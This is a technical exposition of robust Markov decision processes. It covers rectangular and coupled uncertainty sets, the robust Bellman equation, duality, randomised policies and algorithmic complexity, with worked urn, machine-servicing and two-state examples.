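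Taking the convex hull does not make the set in the urn example rectangular, and it can change the worst-case chance of winning. Suppose the single urn has a red share of either exactly 0.1 or exactly 0.9. The agent wins with chance 0.91 in both cases. The convex hull adds all the shares in between, including 0.5, which lowers the worst case to 0.75. With two such urns there are four combinations, the worst of which gives 0.19. Filling in the square does not lower this, because $1-y(1-x)$ changes linearly when only one of the two shares moves, so its minimum over the square is at a corner. On the diagonal both shares move together, and the chance of winning is lowest in the middle. Grand-Clément gives the general result for s-rectangular sets, that replacing the set by its convex hull does not change the worst-case return of a stationary policy.

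Statistical independence between errors in the data does not determine which combinations of true values the agent should consider possible. Suppose the agent draws two separate samples of 25 balls from the same urn, using the first sample to estimate the chance for the first try and the second sample to estimate the chance for the second. The two estimates have independent errors, but they estimate the same number, so an agent that knows this should keep its uncertainty set on the diagonal.

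Even with two urns, independent estimates do not guarantee a rectangular set. Suppose the errors are independent and roughly normal, with equal standard errors. A disc around the estimated pair with a radius of 2.45 standard errors then covers the true pair with 95 per cent probability, and so does a square that extends 2.24 standard errors in each direction. The disc fails the swap test because it allows a large error in one urn only if the error in the other is small. A modeller can also build a rectangular set from dependent estimates. If two intervals each cover their true value with probability 97.5 per cent, both do so together with probability at least 95 per cent, however their errors are related. Grand-Clément notes that a random vector with independent components has a rectangular support. But the support contains every value the vector can take, whereas a confidence region leaves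 out some values that the modeller chooses.

The Markov property applies to each kernel separately. Every kernel in the one-urn game has it, because the agent puts the ball back and earlier draws do not affect the next one, but the set of kernels is not rectangular. The two ideas are easy to confuse because an agent that does not know $p$ can learn from past draws even though they do not affect the next draw under any given kernel. For example, an agent with a uniform prior for $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9 gives a black ball a probability of 0.5 before the first draw and about 0.61 after drawing a black one.

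### Common uncertainty sets

Most uncertainty sets used in practice limit how far the true kernel can be from the nominal kernel, $\hat P$. Whether such a set is rectangular depends on how the modeller divides the permitted error.

| What limits nature's choice | sa-rectangular | s-rectangular |
|---|---|---|
| An interval for each transition probability | yes | yes |
| A separate error budget for each state-action pair | yes | yes |
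| One error budget for all the actions of a state | no | yes |
| One error budget for the whole kernel | no | no |
| One unknown parameter that affects several actions in a single state | no | yes |
| One unknown parameter that appears in several states | no | no |

Uncertainty sets that give each transition probability an interval are rectangular, even though the probabilities in a row must sum to one. Lecture slides from PRISM, a software tool for checking probabilistic systems, give an example with two next states. If the interval for one is 0.1 to 0.4 and the interval for the other is 0.5 to 0.8, the first probability cannot be below 0.2, because the second is at most 0.8. Both definitions permit this constraint because it only links probabilities within a single row.

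Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, write the separate budgets as

$$\mathcal{P}_{sa}=\big\{p\in\Delta(\mathcal{S}):\ \|p-\hat P(s,a)\|\le\kappa_{sa}\big\}$$

and the budget that the actions of a state share as

$$\mathcal{P}_{s}=\Big\{(p_a)_{a\in\mathcal{A}}:\ \sum_{a}\|p_a-\hat P(s,a)\|\le\kappa_s\Big\}$$

where each $p_a$ is a distribution, the double bars measure distance and $\kappa$ is the size of the budget. A small case shows the difference. Suppose that two actions each succeed with an estimated chance of 0.5, and measure the error by how far this chance is off. If each action has its own budget of 0.2, nature lowers both chances to 0.3, and no policy can do better than that. If the two actions share a budget of 0.2, an agent that always takes the same action still gets 0.3. An agent that tosses a coin gets 0.4, because every bit of error that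 nature spends on one action takes effect only half the time. Ho and colleagues accordingly find s-rectangular sets less conservative, although the optimal policy may then have to be randomised. They interpret the distinction through the order of play, in which nature sees the agent's action first in the sa-rectangular case and has to commit beforehand in the s-rectangular one.

A single error budget for the whole kernel connects the states, because error used in one leaves less for the others. In the two-urn game, let the estimate be 0.5 for both urns and let the errors in $x$ and $y$ add up to at most 0.4. The possible pairs then form a diamond inside the square. Nature can move one share to the end of its range or move both part of the way. It does best by splitting the budget evenly, which gives $x=0.3$ and $y=0.7$, and the agent wins with chance 0.51. With a separate budget of 0.4 for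 each urn, the chance is again 0.19. A total budget is a natural way to express that the estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong everywhere at once, but it makes the problem harder to solve. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes decision processes with non-rectangular sets as "very unwieldy", because they lack the recursive equations that make rectangular ones solvable.

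In the single urn example, the same unknown parameter affects several states. The same is true of the drone in an uncertain wind, if the same wind pushes it off course at every location. One link between two states is enough to make the set non-rectangular, even if all the other states are unconnected. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a model in which the transition probabilities are related across only a subset of the states.

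Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the modeller counts as a state. In another example from the PRISM slides, an agent has to reach a goal in exactly two steps. At each step it stays where it is with probability $p$ and otherwise reaches the goal, and $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For a fixed $p$, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is never below 0.24. There is only one uncertain state, so the set is rectangular. But the standard method finds the worst $p$ separately at each step, which gives $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. If the modeller gives each step its own copy of the state, the same $p$ appears in two states. The set is then no longer rectangular, and the example has the same structure as the single urn.

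### The rectangular hull

A modeller who has a coupled set but wants to use the methods for rectangular ones can enlarge the set until it is rectangular. The smallest enlargement that works is the rectangular hull. To build it, collect for each state all the transition probabilities that occur there under some kernel in the set, and then allow every combination:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{P})=\underset{s}{\times}\ \{P(s,\cdot):\ P\in\mathcal{P}\}$$

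Doing the same for each state-action pair gives the sa-rectangular hull, $\mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{P})$, which is at least as large. A set is rectangular exactly when it equals its own hull.

In the one-urn game, the red share on each try can be any value from 0.1 to 0.9, so the hull of the diagonal is the full square. An agent that plans with the hull treats the one urn as two. Goyal and Grand-Clement give the same construction for two states that share an unknown distribution $w$ from a set $\mathcal{W}$. The uncertainty set contains only the pairs $(w,w)$, but its hull, $\mathcal{W}\times\mathcal{W}$, contains every pair of distributions in $\mathcal{W}$.

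Since the hull contains the original set, nature has at least as many options in it, and for every policy $\pi$

$$\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{P})}R(\pi,P)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_{s}(\mathcal{P})}R(\pi,P)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$$

The order stays the same when the agent maximises each term over its policies, so the value computed from the hull is a lower bound on what the agent can guarantee over the original set. Statistical guarantees also hold for the hull, because it contains the true kernel whenever the original set does.

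The bound may be loose, which can lead to a worse decision. In the urn game, the bound is 0.19, but the true worst case is 0.75. An agent that relies on the bound will accept the sure 0.5, although playing would have guaranteed it 0.75. This loses it a quarter of the prize.

The looseness of the bound depends on the rewards as well as on the set. If the urn stays the same but a red ball wins on either try, the chance of winning is $1-(1-p)^2$, with a minimum of 0.19 at $p=0.1$. With two urns, nature would choose a red share of 0.1 in each, which also gives 0.19. Using the hull does not loosen the bound in this game, because the share that is worst for the first try is also worst for the second. The bound is loose only when the worst value of the common parameter differs between states.

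Different sets can also have the same hull. The hull of both the diagonal and the diamond is the square, so an agent that uses the hull gets a worst-case value of 0.19 for both, although the true values are 0.75 and 0.51. Replacing a coupled set with a rectangular subset would not give a guaranteed value, since nature might choose one of the kernels left out. There may also be no largest rectangular subset. Inside the diagonal, every rectangular set is a single point, so using one amounts to assuming that the agent knows $p$.

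Goyal and Grand-Clement expect rectangular sets to be especially conservative when a few common factors drive the transitions in many states, which they think is the case in many applications.

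## How rectangularity makes the worst case computable

Planning with a rectangular set can understate what the agent could guarantee, as it did in the urn game, but it lets the agent compute the worst case one state at a time, with almost the same recursion that solves an ordinary decision process. For sets with no structure, even finding the worst kernel for a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

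### Nature's own decision process

Fix a stationary policy $\pi$ and an s-rectangular set that includes its own boundary. Grand-Clément finds the worst kernel by building a second decision process, the adversarial one, in which nature is the decision maker. The states are the same as before. In state $s$, nature's possible actions are the bundles $P_s$ on the menu $\mathcal{P}_s$, each of which contains a distribution over next states for every action of the agent. When nature picks $P_s$, it receives the reward

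$$r'(s,P_s)=-\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\,r(s,a,s')$$

and the process moves to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(s,a)P_s(a,s')$. The minus sign turns the agent's losses into nature's gains. Nothing in this new process is uncertain, because nature knows $\pi$ and chooses the probabilities itself. The menus may contain infinitely many bundles, but the standard theory still applies, since the rewards and probabilities change continuously with nature's choice.

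A stationary deterministic policy for nature is a list with one bundle for each state. Because $\mathcal{P}$ is the product of the menus, these lists are exactly the kernels in $\mathcal{P}$, so nature's best policy is the worst kernel for the agent. In the one-urn game, the same construction would give 0.19 instead of 0.75, because it would let nature pick a different urn for each try.

Results about ordinary decision processes now carry over. The worst-case value $v^\pi$ of the policy is the only solution of

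$$v(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

and a single kernel attains the minimum in all states at once, so it is the worst one from every starting state. Nature would gain nothing from memory or from random choices, for the same reason that an ordinary agent does not. The set does not have to be convex either, since an ordinary agent can also choose from a finite list of actions.

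For the owner who runs the machine until it breaks, the equation for the working state is

$$v=\min_{q}\big\{1+0.9\,(1-q)\,v\big\}$$

A working machine has a positive value, so nature picks the largest breakdown probability. With an upper limit of 0.3, this gives $v=1+0.63v$, so $v\approx 2.70$, as before.

### The robust Bellman equation

To find the best policy, the agent maximises over its own choice in each state as well. Write $x$ for a probability distribution over actions. The robust Bellman equation is

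$$v(s)=\max_{x\in\Delta(\mathcal{A})}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a x(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

for every state $s$. Let $T$ be the operator that takes a guess $v$ and returns the values on the right-hand side.

$T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. For any fixed $x$ and $P_s$, replacing $v$ by $w$ changes the right-hand side by at most $\gamma d$, because $v$ enters only through an average multiplied by $\gamma$. If every payoff moves by at most $\gamma d$, then so does the minimum over $P_s$, and so does the maximum of those minima. Hence

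$$\|Tv-Tw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any state. It follows that the equation has exactly one solution, $v^\star$, and that repeated application of $T$ approaches it from any starting guess.

This argument works for coupled sets too, as Grand-Clément notes. If the modeller takes $\mathcal{P}_s$ to be all the rows that a coupled set allows in state $s$, the equation still has a unique solution, but it is the value for the set's rectangular hull. Rectangularity is needed to show that $v^\star$ is the value of the original problem.

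The proof compares $v^\star$ with the worst-case value $v^\pi$ of an arbitrary stationary policy $\pi$. Applying $T$ to $v^\pi$ cannot lower it in any state, because $T$ uses the best $x$ in each state and $\pi$ may not. $T$ also preserves order, meaning that if one guess is at least as high as another in every state, it remains so after $T$ is applied to both. Repeatedly applying $T$ to $v^\pi$ therefore gives a sequence that never decreases and converges to $v^\star$, so $v^\pi\le v^\star$ in every state. A policy $\pi^\star$ that uses a maximising $x$ in each state reaches this bound, because $v^\star$ then solves nature's equation for $\pi^\star$. Hence $\pi^\star$ is the best stationary policy from every starting state.

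Robust value iteration sets $v^{t+1}=Tv^t$, and the contraction gives its error:

$$\|v^\star-v^t\|_\infty\le\gamma^t\,\|v^\star-v^0\|_\infty$$

Although $v^\star$ is unknown, the size of the last step bounds the error. If $\|Tv^t-v^t\|_\infty\le\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, then $v^t$ is within $\epsilon$ of $v^\star$, and a policy that attains the maximum for $v^t$ has a worst-case value within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best. These bounds are the same as for an ordinary decision process. Taking the worst case requires more computation per round, but it does not increase the bound on the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy from a given starting error.

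### The machine with a service option

Suppose the machine's owner now has a second action. Running a working machine earns 1, and its breakdown chance $q$ is estimated at 0.1 but could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3. Servicing the machine while it operates earns 0.7 and lowers the breakdown chance to a known 0.05. A broken machine still earns 0 forever, and the discount factor is 0.9. Only one state-action pair is uncertain, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

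Under the nominal model, always running is worth $1/(0.1+0.9\times0.1)=5.26$ and always servicing is worth $0.7/(1-0.9\times0.95)=4.83$. An owner who trusts the estimate runs the machine.

In the robust equation, nature sets $q=0.3$ whenever the owner runs the machine, which leaves

$$v=\max\{\,1+0.63\,v,\ \ 0.7+0.855\,v\,\}$$

Starting from $v=0$, value iteration gives:

| Round | Run | Service | New value |
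|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Limit | 4.04 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

The robust choice is to service. Always servicing guarantees 4.83, while always running guarantees only 2.70. The 4.04 in the last row is the worst-case value of running for one period and then always servicing.

Because the iteration starts from zero, round $t$ also gives the worst-case value when $t$ periods remain. With one or two periods left, the owner should run the machine, since a breakdown then costs little future income. With three or more left, servicing is better. The policy is therefore right by the third round, but the value takes much longer to converge. The general theory guarantees that the stopping test for an error of 0.01 succeeds within 70 rounds, and here it succeeds after 42.

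Servicing the machine leaves the owner 0.44 worse off than running it if the true breakdown chance is 0.1, and 2.12 better off if it is 0.3. Servicing has the higher guarantee whenever the upper limit on that chance exceeds about 0.119, so the owner doesn't need to know the limit exactly. An owner who was sure that the estimate was off by no more than 0.01 would still run the machine.

### Strong duality

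The maximin problem lets the agent commit to a policy before nature responds. One can also reverse the order, so that nature commits to a kernel and the agent then chooses the best policy for it. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the agent does at least as well in the reversed game. Let $\underline{R}(\pi)$ be the lowest return that a stationary policy $\pi$ can earn under the kernels in $\mathcal{P}$, and let $\overline{R}(P)$ be the highest return that any stationary policy earns under the kernel $P$. Strong duality means that the agent does no better by moving second:

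$$\max_{\pi}\,\underline{R}(\pi)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\,\overline{R}(P)$$

The equality holds for every s-rectangular set that is compact (closed and bounded) and convex.

Equalities of this kind usually come from a minimax theorem, which requires a payoff that is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. The return does not satisfy this condition. Suppose the breakdown chance is 0.3 and the owner tosses a coin each period to decide between running and servicing. The machine is then worth 3.30, which is less than 3.77, the average of the values of the two pure policies. A concave function cannot fall below that average. Concavity fails because the policy affects both the income of each period and the number of periods in which the machine works. Grand-Clément points out that in general the return also lacks quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity, the weaker properties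 that would be enough for Sion's version of the theorem.

The way around this is to apply the theorem in one state at a time, with the values of the next states held at $v^\star$. The quantity in the robust Bellman equation,

$$g_s(x,P_s)=\sum_a x(a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^\star(s')\big]$$

is bilinear: it is linear in $x$ for fixed $P_s$ and linear in $P_s$ for fixed $x$. Both players choose from compact convex sets, so the minimax theorem applies, and

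$$\max_x\min_{P_s}g_s(x,P_s)=\min_{P_s}\max_x g_s(x,P_s)=v^\star(s)$$

The agent's maximin choices in each state form a policy $\pi^\star$, and nature's minimax choices form a kernel $P^\star$, which belongs to the uncertainty set because the set is rectangular. The values $v^\star$ solve the ordinary Bellman equation for $P^\star$, so no policy can earn more than $v^\star$ against it. They also solve nature's equation for $\pi^\star$, so no kernel in the set can give $\pi^\star$ a value below $v^\star$. Both sides of the duality equation therefore equal $v^\star$ at the starting state.

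The pair $(\pi^\star,P^\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Some kernels that are worst for $\pi^\star$ do not form an equilibrium with it. If the owner always services the machine, $q$ has no effect, so every value of $q$ is a worst case. But if nature committed to a $q$ below 0.119, such as 0.1, the owner would switch to running the machine.

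Duality also implies that memory cannot improve the agent's worst-case guarantee. Against the fixed kernel $P^\star$, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which no policy, even one with memory, achieves more than $v^\star$. No policy can therefore guarantee more than $v^\star$, and the stationary policy $\pi^\star$ guarantees $v^\star$.

### When the agent has to randomise

If the set is sa-rectangular, nature can minimise separately for each action, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

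$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

The agent computes a worst-case value for each action. Randomising over actions would give a weighted average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

Given the values of the next states, each action has a worst transition row that does not depend on the agent's policy, and nature can use all these rows together. Nature therefore loses nothing by committing first, so strong duality holds without convexity or a minimax theorem.

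An s-rectangular set can make randomisation necessary. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 1/2. The agent starts in the first state and receives no reward while it stays there. Once it reaches the second state, it receives a reward of 1 in every period forever. The first action moves it there with probability $p$, and the second does so with probability $1-p$. If the second action succeeds, the agent also receives an extra reward of 1. The agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0 and 1.

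An agent that always takes the first action gets nothing if $p=0$, and one that always takes the second gets nothing if $p=1$. Every deterministic stationary policy therefore guarantees 0. If the agent takes the first action with probability $x$ on each attempt, its value is

$$v(x,p)=\frac{2\,\big[xp+2(1-x)(1-p)\big]}{1+xp+(1-x)(1-p)}$$

For fixed $x$, this expression moves in only one direction as $p$ grows, or stays constant, so its minimum is at $p=0$ or $p=1$:

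$$\min_p v(x,p)=\min\Big\{\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x},\ \frac{2x}{1+x}\Big\}$$

The first term falls with $x$ and the second rises, so the best $x$ makes them equal. That gives $x^2+2x-2=0$, so $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$. The agent then guarantees about 0.845.

Nature's best commitment happens to be the same number, $p=\sqrt3-1$. Both actions are then worth 0.845, and no mixture of them is worth more. This $p$ lies strictly between the endpoints of the interval. Nature can always find a worst kernel among the extreme points of the set when it responds to a known policy, but it may need a kernel between them when it has to commit first.

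Randomising helps here only because the two actions are linked. With the sa-rectangular hull, every policy would guarantee only 0. The agent may need to mix more actions when nature has more freedom, but Grand-Clément proves that it never needs more than one plus the dimension of $\mathcal{P}_s$. In the example, a single number describes nature's choice, so two actions are enough.

The example also shows why s-rectangular sets need convexity. If $p$ can only be 0 or 1, the best stationary policy still guarantees 0.845, because the worst cases were already at those two values. But an agent with memory can try the first action and, if it fails, conclude that $p=0$ and switch to the second. This plan is worth 1 in both cases. With the whole interval available, nature could choose $p=0.732$, where both actions are equally good and the agent cannot use a failure to pick a better one.

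### Policy iteration

Value iteration slows down as the discount factor approaches 1, because each round then removes only a small part of the error. Robust policy iteration usually does better in that range. It alternates between computing the worst-case value of the current policy, by solving nature's decision process, and choosing the policy that attains the maximum in the robust Bellman equation for those values.

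In the machine example, the owner starts with the policy of always running, which has a worst-case value of 2.70. With this value for a working machine, running gives $1+0.63\times2.70=2.70$ and servicing gives $0.7+0.855\times2.70=3.01$, so the owner switches to servicing. The worst-case value of servicing is 4.83. With that value, running gives only 4.04, so the policy does not change again and the algorithm stops after two evaluations.

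Each evaluation requires solving a whole decision process for nature. A shortcut is to let the agent and nature respond to each other's latest choice, but in the two-state example this cycles forever. If the agent takes the first action, nature chooses $p=0$. The agent then switches to the second action, nature chooses $p=1$, and the agent returns to the first action. The robust method avoids this cycle because the agent improves its policy against every kernel in the uncertainty set, not just the last one nature chose.

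Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann report in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the early algorithms of Satia and Lave and of White and Eldeib have doubtful convergence guarantees, and that several natural variants of robust policy iteration loop forever on some inputs. Their own method saves time by evaluating each policy only approximately, with a tolerance that shrinks by more than the factor $\gamma$ each round. A policy may be worse than the one before it, but the proven upper bound on its distance from the optimum still shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ each round. The method works for both kinds of rectangular set, and in their experiments it was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration.

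### The cost of one update

An ordinary update of all the values takes on the order of $AS^2$ operations for $S$ states and $A$ actions, because it averages over $S$ next states for each of the $AS$ state-action pairs. A robust update must also solve an optimisation problem in each state. General-purpose software can do this, but it becomes slow with a few hundred states.

For many uncertainty sets, the worst row has a simple form. Take a single action with four possible next states, whose values are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and whose estimated probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The expected value is 2.6. Suppose that nature may change the probabilities by a total of 0.6, counting both increases and decreases, so it can move a probability of 0.3 from some states to others. It takes 0.2 from the state with value 4 and 0.1 from the state with value 3, and gives both to the state with value 1. The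 expected value falls to 1.8. Ho and colleagues used this example in 2018 and called the states that lose probability donors and the one that gains it the receiver. Finding the worst row takes little more than sorting the next states by value. If changes to some probabilities count more toward the limit than changes to others, a state can be a receiver at first and a donor later, which makes the transfers harder to track. Their algorithm handles this case too, and on small problems it was over 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver.

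When the actions of a state share one error budget, an algorithm cannot compute the worst case for each action separately. The 2026 algorithms of Ho and colleagues instead guess a number $\beta$ and calculate how much of the budget nature would need to bring every action's value down to $\beta$ or less. For each action, this means finding the distribution closest to the estimate among those with an expected value of at most $\beta$, which is called a projection. If the distances add up to no more than the budget, nature can hold the agent to $\beta$ and the next guess is lower; otherwise, the next guess is higher. Each guess halves the interval that contains the answer.

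In the earlier example, two actions each succeed with an estimated chance of 0.5 and share an error budget of 0.2. Lowering both chances to $\beta$ uses $2(0.5-\beta)$ of the budget, so the budget runs out at $\beta=0.4$. This is the value that the agent obtained by tossing a coin. The method relies on duality within the state because it computes what nature can achieve by committing first.

The running times depend on how the modeller measures distance from the estimate. The table gives Ho and colleagues' running times for s-rectangular sets, omitting constants and the logarithmic factors that depend on the required accuracy.

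| Distance from the estimate | One projection | One update of all states |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary update) | – | $AS^2$ |
| Weighted sum of absolute errors | $S\log S$ | $AS^2\log S$ |
| Weighted sum of squared errors | $S^2$ | $AS^3$ |
| Relative entropy of the candidate from the estimate | $S\log A$ | $AS^2\log A$ |
| Relative entropy of the estimate from the candidate | $S\log A$ | $AS^2\log A$ |

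For absolute errors, the best earlier method took on the order of $AS^3\log S$ operations. General interior-point solvers take about $A^3S^3$ operations in practice for all four distances. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, an ordinary update needs about $10^7$ operations and an interior-point solver about $10^{12}$. The new method for absolute errors needs roughly ten times as many operations as the ordinary update, and the one for squared errors needs 1,000 times as many.

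Relaxing the uncertainty set can also save time. According to Ho and colleagues, a method by Derman and colleagues (2021) solves robust problems almost as fast as ordinary ones by letting nature choose rows that may contain negative entries or not add up to one. No real environment has such rows, so the resulting policies can be too cautious.

### Exact solutions

Value iteration gets closer and closer to the exact values but may never reach them. A strongly polynomial algorithm finds them in a number of arithmetic steps that is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the inputs have. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that ordinary policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. The robust versions of his result date from 2026 and also assume a fixed discount factor.

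The earliest strongly polynomial result, in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), covers sa-rectangular sets that limit the largest error in any entry of a row. A few months later, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the agent's policy revisions separately from nature's choice of the worst case. For every compact sa-rectangular set, the number of times the agent must revise its policy grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. The time needed to evaluate each policy exactly depends on the shape of the set. Evaluation takes strongly polynomial time if the set limits the largest error or the sum of absolute errors. If the set limits the sum of squared errors, deciding whether the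 worst case passes a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem since it was posed in 1976.

Linear programming can also give exact solutions. An ordinary decision process can be solved by minimising the sum of the values subject to the linear conditions that $v(s)$ is at least the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every action. In the robust problem, the right-hand side contains a minimum over nature's choices, so the values that satisfy the conditions no longer form a convex set. Grand-Clément derives a linear program for sa-rectangular sets with flat faces, but it needs a separate block of variables for each deterministic policy. With 20 states and two actions, there are more than a million such policies.

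In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) give a linear program of manageable size for the same class of sets. Its linear constraints encode as many steps of robust policy iteration as the algorithm could need, and its solutions give the exact robust values and all optimal stationary policies. They also prove strongly polynomial bounds for sets that put an interval around each probability, and for Wasserstein sets, which limit how much probability nature can move and give more weight to moves between states that are further apart.

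Nothing similar can work for s-rectangular sets in general. If a linear program with rational inputs has an optimal solution, it has a rational one, but Zhong and Ye show that an s-rectangular problem with rational inputs can have an irrational value and only one optimal policy, whose probabilities are irrational. The two-state example is one such problem. Its inputs are all rational, but the optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$. A computer can approximate this number to any precision, so the restriction matters for the theory of exact algorithms but hardly at all for an agent that needs a good policy.

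## Uncertainty shared between states

A rectangular set lets nature choose the worst case in every state at once, which becomes less plausible as the number of states grows. Suppose a product has to pass ten stages in a row. Each stage succeeds with an estimated chance of 0.9, and the ten estimates have independent, roughly normal errors with a standard error of 0.03. A box that covers all ten true chances with 95 per cent probability extends 2.80 standard errors in each direction. Nature can then lower every chance to 0.816, so the product gets through with probability 0.13. A ball with the same coverage has a radius of 4.28 standard errors, but this limits the combined error across all ten stages. In the worst case, nature spreads the error evenly, which lowers every chance to 0.859 and leaves the product with a probability of 0.22. Both sets have 95 per cent coverage, but the value guaranteed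 with the box is about 40 per cent lower than with the ball.

The ball is a coupled set. Its worst case is easy to find here because the return is a simple product and the agent makes no decisions. Coupled sets generally lack most of the properties that make rectangular problems solvable.

### Evaluating one policy can be NP-hard

A Hamiltonian cycle in a directed graph is a route along the arrows that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-hard. Grand-Clément, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, reduces this problem to a question about the worst case of a single policy.

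Make each of the $n$ vertices a state and give the agent only one action. The process starts in a chosen state $s_0$ and pays 1 whenever it is there. Nature may use any transition probabilities that follow the arrows, provided that the probabilities of entering each state also sum to one:

$$\sum_{s}P(s,s')=1\quad\text{for every state }s'$$

This condition couples the states, because the more probability one state sends to $s'$, the less the others can send there.

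Nature wants to keep the process away from $s_0$ for as long as possible. Let $\tau$ be the time between visits. Under the condition above, the process spends equal shares of time in all the states that it keeps visiting, so the average of $\tau$ is at most $n$. The return is $1/(1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau])$. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$, any variation in $\tau$ around its average only raises $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$, and therefore

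$$R\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}$$

with equality exactly when the process returns after $n$ steps every time. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, nature can reach this bound by following it. Conversely, suppose that some kernel reaches the bound. By a theorem of Birkhoff, the kernel is an average of deterministic ones that each send every state to a different state. Each of these must lead $s_0$ through all $n$ vertices, because otherwise the process would sometimes return early. So the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the worst-case return equals the bound.

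With four vertices in a ring and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.91. If the arrows only connect the vertices in two separate pairs, the process is back at $s_0$ every second step and the return is 5.26. Without the condition on entering probabilities, nature would only need to find a loop that avoids $s_0$, which is easy. The uncertainty set in this proof is convex and has only linear constraints, so the difficulty comes from the coupling between states.

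### No policy is best from every start

For convex rectangular sets, one stationary policy is optimal wherever the process begins. Grand-Clément shows with a small example that this can fail when states share a single parameter. Let the shared parameter $p$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the discount factor be 0, so only the first reward counts. In state A, the agent's better action gives an average reward of $1-p$, and the other gives $-1$. In state B, the agent can pass and get 0, or bet and get $2p-1$ on average.

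An agent that is sure to start in B should pass, since the bet loses 1 if $p=0$. Now suppose that a coin toss decides between A and B. If the agent passes in B, its expected payoff is $(1-p)/2$, which is 0 at $p=1$. If it bets half the time in B, the payoff is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p)+\tfrac12(2p-1)\big]=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$. This is the best it can guarantee. The bet is a hedge, because it pays well exactly when state A pays badly. But the same policy risks a loss of 1/2 when the process is sure to start in B, so no policy is optimal for both starting distributions. Memory cannot help, since only one action counts.

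The agent can see that it is in B before it acts, but its best action there depends on how likely it was to start in A instead. A Bellman equation cannot express this dependence. In the rectangular hull, nature would set $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B. The bet would then no longer work as a hedge, and the agent would pass in whichever state it started.

### Which sets dynamic programming can handle

Dynamic programming solves a decision problem through a Bellman equation, one state at a time. For a coupled set, the robust Bellman equation gives the value for the rectangular hull, although this could happen to be the right value for some coupled sets as well. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, settled for which sets this is guaranteed when the policy is fixed, and the 2026 lecture notes give a version for the maximin problem. For any compact uncertainty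 set $\mathcal{P}$, the following statements are equivalent:

1. For every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct maximin value over the convex hull of $\mathcal{P}$.
2. $\mathcal{P}$ has the simultaneous solvability property.
3. The convex hull of $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular.

To understand the property in the middle, attach a number $U(s,a,s')$ to every possible transition. In each state, nature has the task of choosing the transition probabilities that make the expected sum of these numbers over the actions as small as possible. The set has the simultaneous solvability property if one kernel solves the tasks of all states at once, whatever the numbers are:

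$$\bigcap_{s}\ \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{a,s'}P(s,a,s')\,U(s,a,s')\ \neq\ \emptyset\quad\text{for every }U$$

If a task requires few red balls on the first try and many on the second, no solution works for both tries in the one-urn game, but one exists with two urns.

The proof shows that the three statements imply one another in a cycle. One step derives simultaneous solvability from the assumption that the Bellman equation always works. Let $U$ be any numbers, let the discount factor be 0, and let the process start in each state with equal probability. Let the reward be $U$ minus a constant for each action, with the constants chosen so that mixing all actions evenly is optimal in every state. The Bellman value is then the average of the minima in each state. Because the Bellman equation holds, this average is also the true worst case, so some kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ attains it.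 No state can go below its own minimum, so that kernel must attain the minimum in every state simultaneously.

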